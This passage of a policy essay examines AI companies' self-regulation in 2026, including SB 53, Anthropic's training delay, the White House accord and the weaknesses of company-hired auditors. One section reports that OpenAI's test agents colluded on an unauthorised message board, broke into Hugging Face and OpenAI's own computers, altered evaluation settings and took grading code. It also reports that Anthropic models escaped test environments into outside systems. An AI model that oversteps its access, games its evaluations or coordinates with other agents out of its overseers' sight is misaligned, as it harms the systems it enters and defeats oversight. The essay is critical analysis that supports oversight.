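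That argument may be right, but it also shows that a company's fear of disaster does little to ensure that it acts carefully. As in the earlier example of the ten companies, each would like the whole industry to be careful, but none wants to be the only careful one. A framework that binds a single company is hardest to keep when competitors are close behind, which is also when the public most needs it. The change came less than two months after SB 53 made it illegal for a company to break its own framework. There is no evidence that the law caused the change, but the risk of being fined for breaking a promise gives a company another reason not to make one.

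In November 2026 the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group, organised a statement that called Anthropic "not a safe AI company". Its organisers cited the February decision. *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (The Next Web, November 2026) reported that the signatories ranged from safety researchers to people who want AI to develop faster.

Twelve days later, on November 30, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had postponed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, to January, to improve security and alignment (how reliably a model does what its developers intend). No incident had prompted the delay. Anthropic also paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve. As an experiment, it will wait 14 days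 before using each new frontier model for research on making AI more capable.

Anthropic's delay is better evidence of goal alignment than a statement of concern, because a delay costs money in a race. But Anthropic was also preparing to sell shares to the public, which gave it commercial reasons to look responsible, and outsiders can't tell how much each motive mattered. If the work isn't finished by January and a competitor has released something better by then, Anthropic's decision on whether to extend the delay will test that alignment.

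Anthropic's training delay probably has little effect on the world. The AI Futures Project, a group of forecasters, estimated in *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* (December 2026) that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, or about one day for every two or three weeks that Anthropic waits. The effect is small because Anthropic continues its smaller-scale research and its competitors don't have to wait. A company can therefore make a real sacrifice for safety with very little benefit to the public, which is a reason to want a rule that covers every company.

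### OpenAI's agents break into Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its AI agents could carry out cyberattacks when they broke into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face. The evaluator METR investigated and published *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (August 2026). It found that about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from each other had communicated on an unauthorised message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack. The attack seemed aimed mainly at learning how OpenAI was scoring the test, rather than at stealing the answers.

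OpenAI was a target as well as Hugging Face. By OpenAI's own account, quoted by Zvi Mowshowitz (November 2026) in *AI #195*, five agents used other agents' work on July 19 to run commands on OpenAI's research computers. They changed the evaluation's settings and retrieved private grading code.

OpenAI clearly did not want this to happen, and it called the break-in a "warning shot". In November, California sued the company, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards (Los Angeles Times, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards*, November 2026). No court has ruled on that allegation yet.

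But a company can act only on the dangers its managers take seriously, as at Davis-Besse and Boeing. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) cites a New York Times report that OpenAI executives brushed aside internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. If the report is right, the company had the information it needed and a strong interest in using it, but the people who could have acted on the warnings did not take them seriously.

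Other companies had incidents like OpenAI's. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, notes that Anthropic had reported four cases in which its models got onto the internet from a test environment and entered other organisations' systems without permission, and that Meta had disclosed a similar testing incident. Because companies with different leaders and attitudes to risk had much the same problem, one company's culture can't explain all of it.

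These incidents also reveal a gap in the state laws. SB 53 counts something as a critical safety incident mainly when people are hurt or a catastrophic risk has materialised. A break-in that injures nobody would usually qualify only if a model had deceived its developer to get around the developer's controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, and in a way that showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe. A company's lawyers could dispute each condition. When disasters are rare, near misses are the most useful events for a regulator to learn about, but the law lets companies choose whether to report many of them.

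### METR's investigation and the three dismissals

METR's investigation is one of the more encouraging examples of outside scrutiny in AI. METR was not trying to sell the model, and it publicly described how hundreds of agents had behaved and why, though no law required this. But the records of what the agents wrote and reasoned belonged to OpenAI, so METR depended on the company for access and on employees willing to explain them.

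On October 9, 2026, OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The Associated Press (October 2026) reported the two sides' very different accounts in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*. OpenAI called the researchers' conduct a "breach of trust" and said an investigation had found that they broke its policies on handling sensitive information. It said the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

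The three researchers dispute this and accuse the company of putting its interests before safety. Korbak reported being told that the problem was how the communication with METR was handled, and responded that talking to METR was part of the job. The three wrote in a letter that they feared OpenAI's communications about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety inside the company.

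Outsiders can't settle who is right, because the evidence from OpenAI's investigation isn't public. A company needs to control information about how its models broke into other systems, since attackers could use it. An employee doing honest safety work can still break a reasonable rule. OpenAI may also have applied its rules more strictly to people whose findings were inconvenient.

The damage to trust doesn't depend entirely on which account is true. An employee who sees colleagues lose their jobs in a dispute involving an outside evaluator may tell the next evaluator less. Some of Boeing's representatives were similarly afraid to report pressure, and the FAA never heard some of their concerns. METR, or any later auditor, could have the same problem and would find it hard to notice.

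SB 53 protects safety staff who report serious dangers to the state attorney general, federal authorities or certain people inside the company, but it does not list outside evaluators among the protected recipients. The simplest remedy would be a written agreement, made before an investigation starts, on what employees may tell the evaluator. The evaluator could then publish the agreement so that readers would know what it had been able to ask.

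OpenAI's record on this point was already incomplete in 2024. Wang and colleagues looked for public evidence that companies had given their trust and safety teams enough resources or authority to deal with risks, and found it only for Google and Inflection. OpenAI had the highest overall score but received no credit for this item.

### What six companies agreed with Trump

By the summer of 2026, the federal government wanted its own arrangement. In early August, officials and leading AI companies agreed at the White House on a voluntary framework for frontier models, but the government kept the rules private, which annoyed smaller AI companies, as Nolan (2026) reported in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*.

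On September 29 Trump and the leaders of six companies signed a public agreement, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" is the administration's new name for AI. Sundar Pichai signed for Google, Dario Amodei for Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Elon Musk for xAI (part of SpaceX), and Jensen Huang for Nvidia. Microsoft and Amazon, which had made the 2023 commitments, did not sign.

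The text fills about a page. Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) quotes its four "layers of controls and audits", which each company has to put in place:

- internal controls that monitor what its models can do and how they behave during training and deployment, and that keep them from hacking other systems;
- an internal team that makes sure these controls work and that someone fixes any problems;
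- an independent external auditor or evaluator who assesses whether the controls work;
- an independent committee of the board of directors that receives reports from the internal teams and the auditors and oversees the response.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards and best practices. The accord leaves open whether Congress or regulators might later turn its measures into law.

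At first, none of this had a deadline. On December 3 the companies met the government's AI task force, which is chaired by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists the deadlines that came out of the meeting. By December 31, 2026, each company must form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a roadmap for its technical controls. By January 31, 2027, it must have minimum internal standards for those controls. It also "will aim to" have its board committee meet by then to review its compliance, according to the White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

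The steps come in an odd order. A company may hire its auditor a month before it has the standards that the auditor will check, and its board committee may meet to review compliance on the day the standards are due. The auditor has no deadline to finish. These may be sensible first steps for companies that have never done this before, but by the end of January they will show little more than that each company has hired an auditor and held a committee meeting.

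### Who hires the auditor, who reads the report and what follows a breach

The accord has a company "partner with" an auditor of its own choosing, whom nobody else has to approve. Under the same arrangement, auditors in Gujarat reported that dirty factories were clean. The accord does nothing to make the AI companies' auditors more honest, though they may well be, since they have bigger reputations to protect.

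Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, points out that the accord doesn't define who is qualified to do an audit, what independence means or how to handle conflicts of interest. An audit firm could help a company design its controls and then approve them. It could also agree to check only the safeguards on released products, and truthfully report that they all work while hundreds of agents in an internal test were attacking another company.

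Desai wants minimum qualifications for auditors, disclosure of their commercial ties and outside review of their work. Desai's firm sells accredited audits, so these rules would help it against cheaper competitors. Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026), also by someone in the business, openly argues that a credible market would protect careful auditors from being undercut. Both proposals fit Stigler's theory that industries seek regulation for their own benefit, but the cheap, careless audits in Gujarat suggest that the auditors' concern is justified.

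The auditor's report goes to the board committee, and the accord doesn't require the company to publish it or send it to the government. Zuckerberg said that boards would review these reports independently, according to The Hitavada's *Tech giants vow to safeguard ‘super intelligence’* (2026). A board committee may be independent of the managers, but its members represent the company and its shareholders. In the earlier trillion-dollar example, honest directors who looked only at the company's losses would still have rejected a safety measure that was worth far more to the public than it cost.

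| | 2023 commitments | California's SB 53 | 2026 accord |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides how much risk is acceptable | The company | The company | The company |
| Outside check on compliance | None | No audit required | An auditor whom the company hires |
| Who learns the results | The public, if the company publishes them | The public sees the framework, and the state receives incident reports | A committee of the company's board |
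| Penalty for a breach | None | Up to $1 million per violation | None stated |

Trump called the accord "morally binding". The News International's *Can Trump's voluntary AI safety agreement be enforced?* (2026) reports that the accord states no consequences for a company that ignores it.

Corporate law may fill part of the gap. In 2021 a Delaware court let Boeing's shareholders sue its directors for failing to oversee the safety of its aircraft, and the case settled for $237.5 million. A director who ignored an auditor's written warning about an AI model could face a similar lawsuit, so the written reports may make boards more careful. But these suits usually come after the damage, and the money goes to the company instead of the people it harmed.

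The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can also act against companies that deceive consumers, and breaking a public promise may count as deception. Its chairman, Andrew Ferguson, attended the signing, announced the next morning that the FTC was investigating several of the signatories, and joined the task force days later. The FTC therefore looks like a backstop regulator, but Austin (2026) recalls in *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now* that weeks earlier Trump had threatened to use the government's criminal and regulatory power against the companies if they tried to slow AI development.

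In the model by DeMarzo and colleagues, the threat of government action makes an industry regulate itself more strictly because the government would be stricter still. If AI companies instead expect the government to punish them for being too slow, the threat could make them less careful. It might also discourage a company from following its auditor's advice to hold back a model.

### The administration's case for self-policing

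The vice president told reporters on the day of the signing that the administration prefers working with AI companies to regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*). Trump praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing" and compared the accord to a constitution. The president's adviser David Sacks wrote that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for AI safety. Officials prefer this approach because they fear losing to China and expect heavy regulation to make that more likely.

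Some of the arguments for the accord are good. The companies understand their models better than any agency does, and the government's own testing office has struggled to keep a director. The accord also applies nationwide, and if the companies meet their deadline, they will have outside auditors by the end of 2026, a year before Illinois requires any audit. It brought together rivals who often disagree. Huang and Zuckerberg had reportedly opposed a new AI regulator only weeks before, while Amodei is the industry's most prominent advocate of slowing down. All three accepted an outside auditor and a board committee, neither of which the 2023 commitments had required.

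Zuckerberg and Amodei both called the accord a start. If Congress later required audits, companies with a year of experience could comply more easily, and lawmakers would know more about what works. The gene-synthesis companies' voluntary protocol helped the government in this way.

The case is weaker on incentives. The companies already had strong reasons to avoid the summer's incidents, which happened anyway. The accord adds people inside each company whose job is to notice problems, which should help when managers don't know about a risk. It helps much less when managers know about the risk and decide to go ahead, because the warnings go to those same managers or to the directors who appointed them.

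### The critics' case

Critics objected on the day of the signing. Common Dreams' *'As Dangerous As It Is Absurd'* (2026) collected some of the angriest reactions. Tom Wheeler, a former chair of the Federal Communications Commission, argues more specifically in *Trump's 'morally binding' AI pact is not enough* (2026) that the accord leaves the companies free to define the scope and scale of their own oversight. The accord's text supports this, since each company writes its minimum standards, picks the auditor and agrees with the auditor on what to examine.

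Other critics doubt that audits will achieve much even with better rules. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* warns that a badly designed system of outside assessment could miss the most important risks and protect AI companies more than people. For instance, a company might use a favorable audit as a defense in court. Krywko, in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, reports that AI systems are changing faster than the methods for evaluating them. An auditor might approve controls that worked on last year's model but not on the current one. Aswad (2026), in *Frontier AI and Independent Evaluations*, asks whether even Anthropic's approach to letting outsiders evaluate its models will lead to meaningful oversight.

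Austin's main objection is the lack of accountability, since a few executives and officials meet privately and make decisions, without a vote, that could affect everyone. Austin cites a poll in which 86% of Americans said they would support independent safety standards even if these slowed AI development. Polls like this should be read with some caution, because people can easily favor safety when the question mentions no downside except delay. But the objection would stand even if the public were evenly split, because voters can't punish or reward anyone for audits they never see. The public can't see INPO's grades for nuclear plants either, but it can look up the NRC's inspections of the same reactors. No federal agency inspects AI companies in that way.

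Much of this would be easy to fix. The companies could publish the name of each auditor, what the auditor was allowed to examine and a summary of the findings, with security details removed. They could also send the full report to the government's testing office, so that somebody outside the company would know about a serious warning. They could do all of this without waiting for Congress, and Wang and colleagues had recommended public verification a year before the signing. As things stand, the public might never find out if a company missed the January deadline for its board review.
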